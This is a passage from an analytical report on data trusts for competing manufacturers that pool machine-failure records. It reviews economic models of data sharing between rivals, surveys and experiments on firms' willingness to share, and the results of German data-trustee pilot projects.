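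Participants must decide what will happen to the data and the model if the trust closes. The twelve minimum requirements that Paprica and colleagues drew up do not mention closure, but a trust may run out of money, lose an essential member or finish its work. The data is easier to deal with because the steward can return or delete each firm's records. The model belongs to nobody in particular, and the firms could delete it, transfer it to a new steward, give each member a copy or publish it.

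Deleting the model protects trade secrets best, but it destroys something all three firms paid for and may leave their factories without breakdown warnings. Transferring the model keeps the service running, provided that the new steward accepts the same duties. One principle in *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024) is to share training data as much as possible while keeping necessary restrictions. Publishing the model would fit that principle, but it would also give the model to all of the manufacturers' competitors.

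Giving each member a copy of the model when the trust closes can give some members a reason to close it, even though the rule seems fair. If B could only query the model before, it could get the weights by withdrawing its funding and forcing the trust to close. The firms can avoid this by keeping the same access rules after closure, and by setting aside enough money at the start to run the model for a few months while they find a new steward.

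## Economic models of data sharing between competitors

Even with good rules on access, exit and closure, A will want to know whether pooling would raise its own profit or mainly B's. Several research teams have built mathematical models of the decision to pool. The models show which firms have a reason to refuse and what a steward could do about it, though they do not predict what real managers will do.

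### When the firm with more data refuses

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, assume that a better prediction model lowers a firm's costs. Their main example is a taxi company that uses trip data to schedule its drivers. For manufacturers, the saving would come from fewer breakdowns. The cost of making one unit is

cost = a + b / n^β

This has the same form as the earlier formula for prediction error, where n is again the number of records. The cost with a perfect model is a, and the second term is the extra cost of imperfect predictions. A higher β means an easier learning task.

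Two firms decide whether to pool all their data. They then compete by choosing how much to produce, which economists call Cournot competition, and prices adjust until customers buy everything. The firms pool only if both expect a higher profit. Firm i expects one if

(2 − γ)(n_i^(−β) − (n_i + n_j)^(−β)) > γ(n_j^(−β) − n_i^(−β))

In this condition, n_i is firm i's number of records before pooling, and n_j is that of its rival, firm j. γ (gamma) measures how similar their products are. An extra unit from firm j lowers firm i's price by γ times as much as an extra unit from firm i. The firms do not compete when γ is 0, and their products are almost interchangeable when γ is near 1.

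The bracketed term on the left is firm i's saving from the extra data. The one on the right is its cost advantage over firm j, which disappears once both train on the same records.

Suppose A has 8,000 failure records, B has 2,000, and β = 1. If imperfect predictions cost A €1 per unit, they cost B €4, and with 10,000 pooled records they would cost each firm €0.80. A would save €0.20 per unit but lose its €3 cost advantage over B. The condition becomes (2 − γ) × 0.20 > γ × 3, which holds only if γ is below 0.125. A would therefore pool with B only if they hardly competed. B would save €3.20 per unit and benefit from pooling however similar the products were.

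When β = 1, the condition for A to pool simplifies to γ < 2(n_j / n_i)², where n_i and n_j are the numbers of records A and B hold. If A had 6,000 records and B 4,000, A would pool as long as γ was below about 0.89. Halving B's data relative to A's cuts the threshold to a quarter. The condition does not depend on b, so if breakdowns became ten times as expensive, A would save more by pooling but also lose a bigger advantage, and its decision would stay the same.

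The next table gives the value of γ below which the firm with more data would pool. It includes the case of Bertrand competition, in which firms compete by setting prices.

| Records held by each firm | Firms choose quantities, β = 1 | Firms choose quantities, β = ½ | Firms choose prices, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 2,000 | 0.125 | 0.19 | 0.124 |
| 6,000 and 4,000 | 0.89 | Pools at any γ below 1 | 0.68 |
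| 5,000 and 5,000 | Pools at any γ below 1 | Pools at any γ below 1 | Pools at any γ below 1 |

The larger firm is more willing to share data when the task is harder, because the smaller firm's records can still improve its model considerably. Price competition makes it less willing, because firms that compete on price pass more of their savings on to customers.

The result for firms of similar size depends on assumptions about how customers spend. Tsoy and Konstantinov also try a version in which customers spend a fixed share of their income on two identical products. In that version, the firm with more data always loses by pooling, even if its lead is tiny. In the main version with β = 1, it would pool with a maker of identical products that had at least 71 per cent as much data. In both versions, a firm with a big lead should refuse to pool with a close competitor.

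The firms could also share only part of their data. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that the firms agree on the exchange that maximises the product of their two gains, a standard model of bargaining. B then shares all its data, while A withholds most of its own. With γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the paper's approximate formula gives an exchange of about 240 of A's 8,000 records for all 2,000 of B's.

A may have a sound reason to refuse to pool data even when pooling would benefit the market as a whole. Pooling raises the combined gains of firms and customers as long as the firms' costs are fairly close to begin with.

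### How equal firms can lose

On these figures, A, B and C should be willing to pool their data when each has 400 records. Tong and Manea (2026), in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, are less optimistic. They model firms whose machines produce training data as they work, with predictive maintenance as one example. The firms install machines in the first period, and the data from those machines make production more efficient in the second.

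If the price of the product is fixed, pooling data raises the firms' total profit. But if the price depends on how much they all produce, each firm may earn less than it would have without pooling, because every firm becomes more productive and the price falls.

Whether the manufacturers gain from sharing data depends on how far the price falls when output rises. Suppose the three together sell 1,000 parts a week at €100 each, and fewer breakdowns raise their output by 10 per cent. If the price falls to €95, their revenue rises from €100,000 to €104,500. If it falls to €90, their revenue drops to €99,000, and customers get the whole benefit. Tong and Manea conclude that laws forcing all industries to share data would be a mistake.

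The firms in their model cannot remove machines once installed, and always run them at full capacity. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, firms can choose their output freely after their costs change, which may be why equal firms do better there. A factory that can cut a shift when prices fall probably lies between the two models.

Tong and Manea also find a free-rider problem, even when the price is fixed. A firm that installs a machine early pays for it alone, while its rivals share the data. Firms therefore install fewer machines at first than would be best for them as a group.

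### Giving each firm a different amount of data

Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, propose a rule that would remove the larger firm's reason to refuse to share data. The firms in their model compete on the quality of their predictions and do not set prices. Hotel search sites are an example, since the hotels set the room rates. A customer is more likely to choose a site that makes good recommendations, and then books if the site offers a suitable hotel.

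A firm's profit is therefore its market share multiplied by its precision, the chance that a visitor accepts the offer:

profit of firm i = P(N_i) × P(N_i)^r / [P(N_1)^r + … + P(N_m)^r + outside firms]

Here N_i is the number of records firm i has after sharing, m is the number of firms in the arrangement, and P(N) is the precision of a model trained on N records. The exponent r measures how sensitive customers are to differences in precision. The last term is the attraction of firms outside the arrangement.

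Each firm sends a copy of its data to a trusted central entity, a job that would suit a steward. The entity gives the firm with the most data everything. It gives every other firm just enough records to keep its precision in the same proportion to the leader's as before:

P(N_i) = P(n_i) × P(all records) / P(n_largest)

Market shares depend on these proportions, so the firms keep the same shares relative to each other. Suppose P(n) = n / (n + 1,000), r = 1 and there are no outside firms. Firm A has 8,000 records and firm B has 2,000.

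1. Alone, A's precision is 8,000 / 9,000, or 88.9 per cent, and B's is 66.7 per cent, three quarters of A's. A attracts 57 per cent of the customers.
2. A receives all 2,000 of B's records, and its precision rises to 10,000 / 11,000, or 90.9 per cent.
3. B's precision has to be three quarters of that, or 68.2 per cent. This takes about 2,143 records, so B receives about 143.

Both firms become 2.3 per cent more precise and keep their market shares, so each firm's profit rises by 2.3 per cent. The next table compares this result with full pooling, in a market that would yield €10 million in profit if every customer found a suitable offer.

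| Arrangement | A's profit | B's profit | Customers who find a suitable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | €5.08 million | €2.86 million | 79.4% |
| Unequal amounts, fixed shares | €5.19 million | €2.92 million | 81.2% |
| Full pooling | €4.55 million | €4.55 million | 90.9% |

Full pooling would cut A's profit by 10.5 per cent and raise B's by 59 per cent. The unequal rule protects A but produces only about a sixth of the total gain from full pooling. With no outside firms, every firm's percentage gain equals the percentage by which the pool improves the largest firm's model, so all the firms gain little if that model has little room to improve.

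Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested the rule on public data from the travel site Expedia. They trained models to predict which of 100 groups of similar hotels a customer would book, and counted a prediction as correct if the right group was among the model's top one, three or five guesses. They divided 20,000 records among two to ten imaginary firms of unequal size and calculated each firm's profit. The gains ranged from 8 per cent, for two very unequal firms with the easiest task, to 68 per cent, for several firms of similar size with the hardest.

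Only the accuracy figures in this test come from real data. The researchers calculated the market shares from their formula and did not observe customers moving between sites. The gains also grew with the number of firms, partly because the researchers fixed the total at 20,000 records, so even the largest firm started with less data when there were more firms.

### Under-reporting

A firm might try to cheat by declaring only some of its records, keeping the rest for its own model while giving its rivals less. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that, under their rule, withholding records never benefits the firm if each extra record improves precision by less than the one before, as in the example above.

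If B declared 1,000 of its 2,000 records, the rule would treat it as a much weaker firm and give it only about 25 records in return. B's profit would be about the same as with no sharing. If A declared 6,000 of its 8,000 records, the two firms would look more alike, so A would help its rival by giving B 240 records instead of 143.

The accuracy curves from the Expedia data did not quite meet the condition for the proof, so the researchers searched for cases where a firm could profit by misreporting. A firm that misreported alone could raise its profit by at most 0.038 per cent. When two firms under-reported at once, one of them could gain up to 1.42 per cent.

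These results cover only the number of records. A firm could still fill its quota with records it had chosen or spoiled so that its rivals would learn little from them. The steward would therefore need to check the records' quality.

### Keeping data confidential and allocating the benefit

These models distinguish two roles for a steward. In a confidentiality role, it keeps each firm's records secret and makes sure everyone uses them only as agreed. In an allocation role, it also decides how much each firm gets from the pool.

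In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, A refuses to share its data because the agreed use would remove its cost advantage, even though the model includes no leaks, misuse or legal risk. Tsoy and Konstantinov point out that firms may turn down federated learning for the same reason, even if they have no privacy concerns. A steward that pools the data securely and gives everyone the same trained model therefore does not remove A's reason for refusing.

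A steward with an allocation role can remove that reason without handing out records. It could train A's model on all 10,000 records and B's on 2,143, and let each firm query only its own model. The usual form of federated learning would not allow this, because it gives every firm the same model.

The drawback of this rule is that the leader keeps its lead. B contributes 2,000 records, receives 143 and remains exactly as far behind A, proportionally, as before. A Shapley valuation would reward B for what its data adds, whereas this rule is based on what each firm already had. B still gains compared with no agreement, but a small firm could not use the trust to catch up. A rule that deliberately keeps market shares fixed also carries a serious risk under competition law.

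A payment from B to A could achieve more than holding back data. In the example, full pooling costs A about €0.53 million and benefits B by about €1.69 million. If the firms pooled everything and B paid A €1.1 million, each would be over €0.5 million better off than with no sharing. Both would also do better than under the unequal rule, and more customers would find what they wanted. But, as with compensation for licensing the model to D, the steward would have to rely on A's own estimate of its loss.

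A steward can also choose what the firms share with each other. *Prediction-sharing During Training and Inference* (Gafni, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2024) considers two competitors, such as banks deciding whom to lend to. The banks can share what they learned in training, their predictions about each new applicant, both, or neither. If both banks make the same decision about an applicant, they split the profit or loss.

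Each of the four options can be the best that both banks would accept:

- **Neither** is best when a bad loan costs as much as a good one earns. The weaker bank would simply follow the stronger one's predictions and take half of its profit.
- **Both** is best when the banks are equally accurate, because each improves the other's decisions to the same extent.
- **Training only** can be best when the weaker bank may discover that its model adds little to its rival's. It then stops lending and avoids losses, and the stronger bank keeps the market, a result that a competition authority might not welcome.
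- **Live predictions only** can be best when one bank has worked out which of two theories about borrowers is right and the other knows more about the individual applicants.

This complicates the choice between giving firms a model and giving them only its outputs. Sharing only the outputs protects the steward's control, but whether it is also good for both firms' profits depends on the market.

### Groups that leave some firms out

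With three or more firms, an agreement that benefits everyone can still fail because some of them could do better without the rest. Suppose A, B and C have 400 records each and β = 1. Under Tsoy and Konstantinov's profit formula, all three earn more by pooling than by staying apart. But if γ is above 0.5, A and B would earn even more by pooling only their own 800 records and leaving C with higher costs. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's simulations with three and four firms of random sizes, firms formed smaller groups when their products were more alike.

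*The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) defines a data exchange as stable if no group of firms could leave, share data among themselves and all gain market share even if the remaining firms responded by pooling all their data.

A stable exchange always exists if customers all go to the most accurate firm, but may not exist if that firm gets the most customers and the others keep some. In the second case, even a slight improvement wins a firm some customers, so it may give away a lot of data to get a little. Offers like that can draw partners away from any existing agreement.

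The second kind of market seems closer to how manufacturers compete, since customers also care about delivery times, service and old relationships. Colin-Mourre and colleagues also assume this kind of market. Their rule guarantees that each firm does better than with no sharing, but a smaller group might still do better on its own. However, the instability result may not carry over, because firms in Tang's model care only about market share, while firms in Colin-Mourre and colleagues' model also care about how many visitors buy.

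Tang and colleagues prove that a stable exchange exists again if firms that share data also split their revenue equally. This rule is hardly practical for rivals, because a firm that must share its revenue equally with its competitors has much less reason to compete with them. A more modest remedy would be a contract that requires firms to give notice before leaving and bars them from using the pooled data in a breakaway group.

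### Small firms against a dominant one

Firms may be more willing to help each other if they face a much stronger rival. In *Coopetition Against an Amazon*, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2020) study two small retailers and a trusted mediator that decides what each retailer learns. "Coopetition" means cooperation between competitors, and "an Amazon" is a large firm that already knows what every customer wants.

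The introductory example has two products, X and Y, and each customer has two traits, each either 0 or 1. The first retailer knows only the first trait, and the second retailer knows only the second. With the numbers below, each retailer does best by offering X when it sees a 0 and Y when it sees a 1. If more than one retailer offers a customer the right product, the customer picks one of those retailers at random.

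| Traits | Customers in every 100 | Product they want | Who offers it without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 60 | X | Both retailers |
| 0, 1 | 25 | Y | The second retailer |
| 1, 0 | 12 | Y | The first retailer |
| 1, 1 | 3 | X | Neither retailer |

Without sharing, the first retailer sells to 42 customers and the second to 55. If they shared everything, each would sell to 50, so the second would refuse. The mediator can instead reveal a customer's two traits only if both traits equal 1. The retailers then split three customers whom neither would have served without sharing, and end up with 43.5 and 56.5. The mediator makes the deal acceptable to both by withholding some information, as it does under the fixed-share rule.

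A dominant firm changes the small retailers' incentives to share, because it offers every customer the right product and takes its share of each group. Without sharing, the first small retailer now sells to 26 customers and the second to 32.5. With full sharing, each sells to 33.3. The second retailer therefore gains from an exchange it would refuse if there were no dominant firm, because most of the extra customers come from that firm. The second retailer would sell to slightly more customers, 33.5, if the mediator revealed only the last group, but the first would sell to only 27. The mediator would therefore have to choose which retailer to favor.

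Gradwohl and Tennenholtz prove a general result about two small firms whose combined data reveals exactly what each customer wants. If sharing that data can increase the firms' total sales when they compete only with each other, it can also do so when they face a dominant firm.

The result can reverse if some uncertainty remains after the small firms combine their data. Suppose that, of 100 customers, 50 want X, 30 want Y and 20 want Z, and the firms cannot tell which customers want which product. Without sharing, one firm offers X and the other, misled by its partial data, offers Z. After sharing, both know that X is the most popular and Y comes second.

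With no dominant firm, one of the two firms then switches to Y, because it gets all 30 customers there instead of half of the 50 who want X. Their combined sales rise from 70 to 80. With a dominant firm, a firm that switched to Y would have to split those 30 customers with it and make 15 sales, whereas a three-way split of the X customers gives each firm 16.7. Both firms therefore offer X, so sharing leaves them competing for the same customers, and their combined sales fall from 35 to 33.3.

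If A, B and C competed with a much larger manufacturer that had its own failure records, the first result would probably be the better guide. Predicting spindle failures lowers the firms' costs without pushing them towards the same customers, and some of the orders they gain would come from the larger firm. A steward might therefore find it easier to recruit small firms that share a powerful competitor than firms whose main rivals are each other.

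### Where the assumptions may fail

Most of the models treat firms' records as interchangeable. In practice, B's 2,000 records might include faults that A has never seen, which would make them far more valuable to A than another 2,000 like its own. B could then demand more than 143 records in return. However, differences in data do not always change the decision to pool. In one extension of Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, these differences reduce the value of pooling by the same proportion for both firms, and the threshold for γ stays the same.

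The steward must also know how precision improves with more data. To measure this, Colin-Mourre and colleagues had to train models at 20 dataset sizes, averaging 20 models at each size. In a real trust, the steward could measure the precision of a model trained on 10,000 records only after A and B had deposited their records. The firms would have to join based on an estimate, or agree that either could withdraw its data after the test.

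The market may not work as the formulas assume. A manufacturer wins orders on price, quality and delivery, which depend only partly on breakdowns. If better predictions saved A and B 0.1% of their costs, A might not care much about B's gain, but the project might not be worth the trouble to either firm. The models also leave out the steward's cost. In the example with fixed shares, the two firms together gain about €180,000, so a steward that cost €200,000 would use up the whole benefit.

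All of the models cover only a short period. With 57 per cent of the customers, A would keep collecting more data than B each year. B might accept this if it would otherwise fall further behind, or it might look for another partner.

Gradwohl and Tennenholtz assume that the retailers give the mediator true information. They argue that a service provider often hosts the data already, and that a firm receiving poor recommendations would eventually notice and leave. This argument is less convincing for breakdown records, because a failure the model missed could just as well be bad luck.

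The models also assume that firms know roughly how much data their rivals have and choose whatever earns them the most. In practice, a manager at A may have only a vague idea of B's records and no estimate of γ, and may refuse to share data simply because B is a competitor.

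## Surveys and survey experiments on willingness to share

ZEW, a German economic research institute, surveyed 1,400 companies and concluded that many were missing out on the benefits of sharing data. According to ZEW's *Data Sharing*, companies could be encouraged to share by secure technical and legal frameworks, arrangements in which each firm gets data in return, and payment. A steward could help provide all three.

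### Manufacturing managers and perceived control

Managers who feel in control of their data are much more willing to share it, according to a survey in *Stimulating data marketplace adoption in manufacturing* (Abbas, Kool and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 299 people who worked in manufacturing in the UK, the US and the EU, most of them managers, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

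Everyone read the same scenario. Their company had sensors on all its machines and could sell the data on an online marketplace at a fair price and with almost no effort, but the data might give a competitor an advantage. The marketplace's operator was a new company, independent of the big technology firms and interested only in helping others exchange data. Buyers had to say which data they wanted, what they would use it for and what they would pay. Once buyer and seller agreed, a "smart contract", a program that carries out the terms automatically, could, for example, give the buyer access to the data for a fixed period.

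Respondents then used a 1-to-7 scale to rate statements about their control over the data, trust in the buyers, the risks, and willingness to share. Abbas and colleagues fitted a structural equation model, which estimates how strongly each attitude is related to the others. The estimates are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

| Link in the model | Change when the first attitude rises by one standard deviation |
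|---|---|
| Control and willingness to share | +0.49 |
| Control and perceived risk | −0.58 |
| Perceived risk and willingness to share | −0.27 |
| Control and trust in buyers | +0.77 |
| Trust in buyers and willingness to share | +0.14 |

In this model, feeling in control makes managers more willing to share, both directly and by lowering the risk they see. A manager who feels one standard deviation more in control is 0.49 more willing to share. That manager also sees 0.58 less risk, which adds about 0.16 (0.58 × 0.27) to willingness. The reduction in perceived risk accounts for about 21 per cent of control's effect. The model explains 66 per cent of the variation in willingness.

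The route through trust accounts for an estimated 13 per cent, but this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Trust may still matter, because it had a small direct link with willingness to share. Managers who felt in control also usually trusted the buyers, which makes the effects of control and trust hard to separate.

Also, no group read about a marketplace with weaker controls. A manager who likes new technology might give high scores for both control and willingness without one causing the other. The model fits the answers rather loosely. Its RMSEA, a common measure of misfit, is 0.115, and researchers usually look for 0.08 or less.

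Concern about competitive advantage is only one of five worries in the risk score, so the survey does not show how far control relieves it. Among managers who considered their data sensitive, the link between control and lower perceived risk was only about half as strong as among other managers, so control may do less to reassure firms that have more to lose from sharing.

Managers may also have felt more in control than they would have been. The scenario described the marketplace's record of transactions as impossible to hack, but a smart contract that ends a recipient's access to data cannot delete a copy the recipient has already made.

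### Giving up control to a steward

Each firm on the marketplace sets its own terms, whereas in a data trust A hands some of those decisions to the steward. If that lowered a manager's sense of control by one standard deviation, the model predicts that willingness to share would fall by nearly two thirds of a standard deviation, counting both the direct effect and the effect through risk. Trust in the buyers would have to rise by more than four standard deviations to offset this, which is hardly realistic.

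This arithmetic assumes that the links are causal, and it concerns trust in buyers. Abbas and colleagues did not measure trust in the operator, and because they told everyone that it was independent, they could not test the effect of its independence. Their results may still support the case for a steward. If firms care more about controlling what buyers do than about trusting them, a steward that enforces the terms could give A some of that control without A having to trust B.

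Whether a firm gains or loses control by joining a data trust depends on what it would otherwise do with its records. If it would have emailed them to another party, a steward that can audit the recipient and cut off its access gives the firm more control. If it would have kept them to itself, joining gives it less. Most firms that need persuading to join would probably have kept their records to themselves.

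The firms can keep some control inside the trust, such as a right to approve new uses or to withdraw records before the steward releases a model. But if they kept every decision, the steward would be little more than an administrator.

A firm that gives up control also needs grounds for trusting the steward. *Private sector trust in data sharing enablers in the European Union* (2024) examines what those grounds might be. It is a review of academic and policy literature, with no survey of firms. It considers competition, privacy and reputational risks, and assesses seven ways of making firms more confident:

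- encryption and other techniques that protect the data
- intermediaries that connect data holders with users
- software platforms for exchanging data
- help from governments, such as clear rules and subsidies
- contracts that set out what each party may do
- trials of new methods under a regulator's supervision
- staff and procedures for handling data responsibly

The paper argues that the seven remedies work by reducing the risks that firms perceive and increasing their control over how others use the data. All seven have weaknesses. An intermediary, for example, can supply contracts and supervise the technology, but its plans for growth, prices and partnerships may undermine its neutrality. Some carmakers prefer to keep their data and forgo the income, because even data sold to a buyer that poses no threat may leak to a competitor. The paper gives good reasons for distrust, but it does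 not measure how common that distrust is or how much any of the remedies reduces it.

### Experiments that vary who handles the data

*Cutting out the trusted third party in business-to-business data exchange* (Agahari, Petronia and de Reuver, 2021) tested whether firms would rather do without an intermediary. A trusted third party does the calculation on data that companies send it, and can usually read that data. Multi-party computation is a cryptographic method that lets companies compute the result together without showing their data to anyone. The random numbers that A and B use to mask their updates in federated learning are a simple example.

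The 106 participants, who represented decision-makers in logistics companies, were more willing to share sensitive data through multi-party computation and considered it more secure and trustworthy. *Multiparty Computation* (Petronia, 2020) appears to describe the same experiment. Two groups tried matching mock-up applications, one for each method, and rated them before and after. Based on participants' comments, Petronia attributes the preference to not having to depend on a data processor with access to the raw data.

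This finding should concern any steward that plans to store readable records. It is weaker evidence against stewards in general, because a steward could use multi-party computation itself and still decide who may use the results. The experiment compared two technologies and did not test whether duties of loyalty or impartiality would have made the third party more acceptable. Petronia also limited the study to the point at which firms hand over their data, where the main worry is confidentiality, so it did not cover what a rival might gain from the results.

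For *Farmers' Willingness to Share Data*, Turland and Slade surveyed 561 grain farmers in Saskatchewan, Canada, in late 2017. Each farmer considered twelve offers to join a programme that would combine detailed data from many farms. The offers differed in which organisation would run the programme, the payment (from a $50 charge to a $100 reward), and whether farmers would get something useful back, such as a comparison of their yields with those of other farms.

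| Who runs the data pool | Offers that farmers accepted |
|---|---|
| University researchers | 51% |
| Suppliers of crop inputs, such as seed and fertiliser | 42% |
| Grower associations | 37% |
| Equipment manufacturers | 29% |
| Financial institutions | 28% |
| Government | 25% |

Overall, farmers accepted 36 per cent of the offers. The gap in acceptance between universities and government was 26 percentage points, which was larger than the effect of money. A $50 reward raised acceptance from 29 to 42 per cent, and doubling the reward added only five points.

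The choice of steward therefore matters to these businesses, but they did not simply prefer the most neutral one. Input suppliers, which have a commercial interest in the data, ranked at least as high as the farmers' own associations, while government, which does not sell farm inputs, came last. Familiarity or a fear of regulation may explain this better than neutrality.

Grain farmers also have less to fear from each other than A, B and C do. One farm's harvest is too small to move the price of wheat, so a farmer loses almost nothing when a neighbour's yield improves. When Turland and Slade asked farmers whether others' access to information about their farm would put them at a disadvantage, the average answer was 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

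We found no experiment that offers firms the same exchange with and without a neutral steward and compares their willingness to share. To isolate the concern about competitive advantage, such an experiment would also have to vary whether the other party was a competitor. Suppose that, without a steward, 60 per cent of managers would share with a firm in another industry and 20 per cent with a competitor. If a steward raised these figures to 70 and 30 per cent, the gap would remain 40 points, and the steward would have eased some general worry, such as the fear of leaks. If it raised them to 70 and 50 per cent, the gap would halve, and the steward would have made managers less afraid of competitors in particular.

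In *Governance, Trust, and Farmers' Willingness to Share Data*, Salita and Yang outline an experiment that would randomly assign 375 grain farmers in western Canada to read about government control, a farmers' cooperative, a voluntary industry association, or no governance model. The last group would provide the baseline that Turland and Slade lacked, but the design does not vary whether the recipients of the data are competitors.

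### How individuals rate data trustees

In *Balancing Privacy and Data Utilization*, Lassak, Püschel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 714 people in Germany and 1,036 in the United States, matching each country's population by age, gender and education. Each participant read two short vignettes about Dawi, an imaginary service that would pass their data on to others. The researchers used a made-up name because the word "trustee" might itself have inspired trust.

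The vignettes covered medical records, cars, internet use and connected devices at home. The researchers randomly varied eight features:

- who operated the service
- whether the data was anonymous
- whether the service stored, combined or analysed it
- where it kept the data
- who received the data
- whether recipients got a copy or could only view it
- what the participant got in return
- who monitored the service

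On a scale from 1 (very unlikely to use Dawi) to 7 (very likely), the average answer was 3.1 in Germany and 3.8 in the United States. Depending on the type of data, 31 to 41 per cent of German answers were a 1, compared with about a quarter of American answers. These averages include badly designed versions of Dawi, so a well-designed version would probably score higher.

Anonymity, payment and the choice of recipient changed people's answers for some types of data. The operator and the monitoring had no significant effect for any type of data in either country. People may not care who runs a data trustee, but the study may also have been too small to detect a difference. Each type of data received roughly 360 German ratings, or about 120 for each kind of operator. The answers varied so widely that a difference of less than half a point could easily have gone unnoticed.

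The eight features and characteristics such as age and concern about privacy together explained at most 16 per cent of the variation in any group. Much of the rest probably comes from general attitudes that no design would change. Lassak and colleagues expect a firmly opposed group to remain even if data trustees become common.

*Public perceptions of good data management* (Hartman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2020), an earlier British study, did find clear preferences about who should be in charge. In May 2019, 2,169 adults were surveyed about eight ways of managing personal data. Each person rated four of them, chosen at random, from 0 to 10.

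| Approach | Who decides about the data | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data store | The individual | 7.7 |
| Public regulator | Organisations, under a regulator that can fine them | 7.6 |
| Data ID card | The individual, by opting out of collection | 7.5 |
| Independent organisations for different kinds of data | The organisations, in the interests of all parties | 6.4 |
| Public data commons | Everyone has access under common rules | 6.3 |
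| Independent party | A party that the individual nominates | 6.2 |
| Data cooperative | The members or their elected board | 5.9 |
| Current practice | The company providing the digital service | 4.9 |

Hartman and colleagues treated the two kinds of independent steward as versions of a data trust. Both scored well above current practice but more than a point below the top three approaches. The researchers also ran a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent chose between randomly paired options three times. The same three approaches did best, and respondents were at least 30 percentage points more likely to choose any of them than current practice.

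The descriptions may have raised the personal data store's score. Respondents read that it would give them secure, personal control, but not that they might have to spend time answering requests for access. Hartman and colleagues also point out that the options can work together, so a regulator could oversee a data trust. The regulator's high score suggests that people will accept an outside body if it has the power to punish misuse.

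The two studies are more consistent than they seem. When Lassak and colleagues asked directly about supervision, about half of the participants in each country viewed government monitoring favourably, and Americans preferred non-profit operators to businesses or government. These preferences had no measurable effect when supervision and operator were two features in a longer description. People may like oversight when asked about it but rarely base a decision on it.

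### What stated intentions can show

Random assignment lets researchers show that a feature changed people's answers. While there are few working data trusts to observe, survey experiments are useful because they can expose an unpopular design before anyone builds it, though they do not show that people will act as they say.

Surveys can understate or overstate willingness to share. Turland and Slade cite an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students who said they valued privacy readily gave up data for a small incentive. Surveys of individuals may therefore exaggerate their reluctance. The scenario that Abbas and colleagues used probably has the opposite bias, because it removed most of the practical obstacles by assuming a fair price, compatible systems and hardly any training. A and B would have to negotiate the price and spend months reconciling their logs.

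A manager's answer may also differ from the company's decision. The head of maintenance at A may be keen to join, but the lawyers may worry about trade secrets and the sales director about losing orders to B. A survey misses these disagreements if it covers only one person per firm, or if the researchers cannot tell which firms the respondents work for.

Survey answers would be more reliable if respondents had something at stake. *Data Sharing Between Firms*, a laboratory experiment planned for 2020 at the University of Passau in Germany, put students in the role of firms and gave them a financial stake in how much data they shared with each other. This is closer to a real choice, though losing a few euros is not comparable to a manufacturer losing a customer. The organisations interviewed in the German pilots had to deal with actual data and partners.

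### Why individuals are a poor guide to rivals

Individuals mostly fear that someone will identify them or misuse their data, and anonymity helps with both. It helps A much less, because B can benefit from a better maintenance model without knowing which records came from A.

Contributors to a medical data trust also don't compete with each other. If one patient's records improve another's treatment, the first patient loses nothing and may be pleased to have helped. Lassak and colleagues' participants in both countries thought data trustees would be more useful to society than to themselves, and some cited the benefit to others as a reason to take part. A, however, may stay out mainly because taking part would benefit others in its market.

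Individuals have little bargaining power, since one person's records hardly matter to a large database. Firm A supplies a third of the failure records, so it can demand changes to the rules or make the project much less useful by refusing to join. It can also afford to have a lawyer read the contract and an auditor inspect the steward. A firm that does this is more likely than a member of the public to notice who operates the trust and what else the operator sells, so the finding that the choice of operator made no difference may not apply to firms.

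Lassak and colleagues expect it to be easier to find reasons for businesses to set up data trustees than to persuade individuals to use them, but their survey did not include firms. The prediction is plausible for a manufacturer and its supplier, which both gain if a machine runs longer, but much less certain for companies that sell to the same customers.

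## What publicly funded pilots found

From 2021 to 2025, Germany's federal research ministry paid 20 project teams, usually up to €800,000 each, to develop data trustees and try them in practice. This is probably the largest test of the idea so far. The consultancy Technopolis and three partners followed the projects for three years, and Kreutzer and colleagues published the results in September 2025 and a corrected edition in November.

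Five of the projects dealt with health data and two with city data, while four were not tied to a single sector. The other nine each covered a different field, including wind power, forestry, logistics, plant breeding and IT security. Most ran for two to three years.

The researchers first read the literature and looked at six schemes outside the programme, then surveyed and interviewed the project teams about obstacles, and finally asked about solutions. They also interviewed 23 outside experts, including Jack Hardinges.

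The study was not meant to evaluate the individual projects or the programme. The ministry that funded the pilots also commissioned the study. One of the study's partners is a Fraunhofer institute, and other Fraunhofer institutes took part in five of the projects. These ties may have caused little bias, since the findings are not especially flattering, but the findings rest largely on the teams' accounts of their own work.

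### Few projects became permanent

Kreutzer and colleagues report that few trustees moved into permanent operation and that Germany has hardly any established ones. They do not say how many projects kept running after their funding ended. Timing explains some of this, since the last project ended only in June 2025. But four had finished by the end of 2023, so they had well over a year to find other money.

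Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that the pilots confirmed their starting hypothesis that data trustees can improve the balance between the value and the risk of sharing data. The evidence supports the weaker claim that data trustees can probably be built, since the teams identified the technical and legal requirements and tried out ways of meeting them. The study gives no figures on whether organisations shared more data than they would have without a trustee.

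### What held the projects back

The study explains the reluctance to share data as a "value-risk dilemma". A takes on risks and costs as soon as it hands over its failure records, but the value appears only later, and only if somebody builds a useful model. B cannot tell in advance what the records are worth, so it will not offer much for them. A steward can help by lowering the risk, raising the value or making either easier to estimate.

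The most basic difficulty was finding organisations to supply data and others to use it. Low risk and low cost do not give anyone a reason to join, and many organisations had little interest in access to data without a particular use for it. Looking for a use is risky and often falls outside a firm's main business, and a trustee that only passes data along leaves that risk to its customers. One expert advised trustees to see themselves first as developers of a specific technology, such as AI for one industry, and second as promoters of data sharing. Medicine was an exception, because researchers already know what they can do with patient records.

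Kreutzer and colleagues therefore suggest that trustees look for uses themselves and bring the right organisations together. That requires someone the industry respects, who knows the machines, the markets and the people. A, B and C already have a use for their shared data, but they would want the same kind of person. A former head of maintenance at one of the firms would be an obvious candidate, but the other two might well doubt that person's impartiality.

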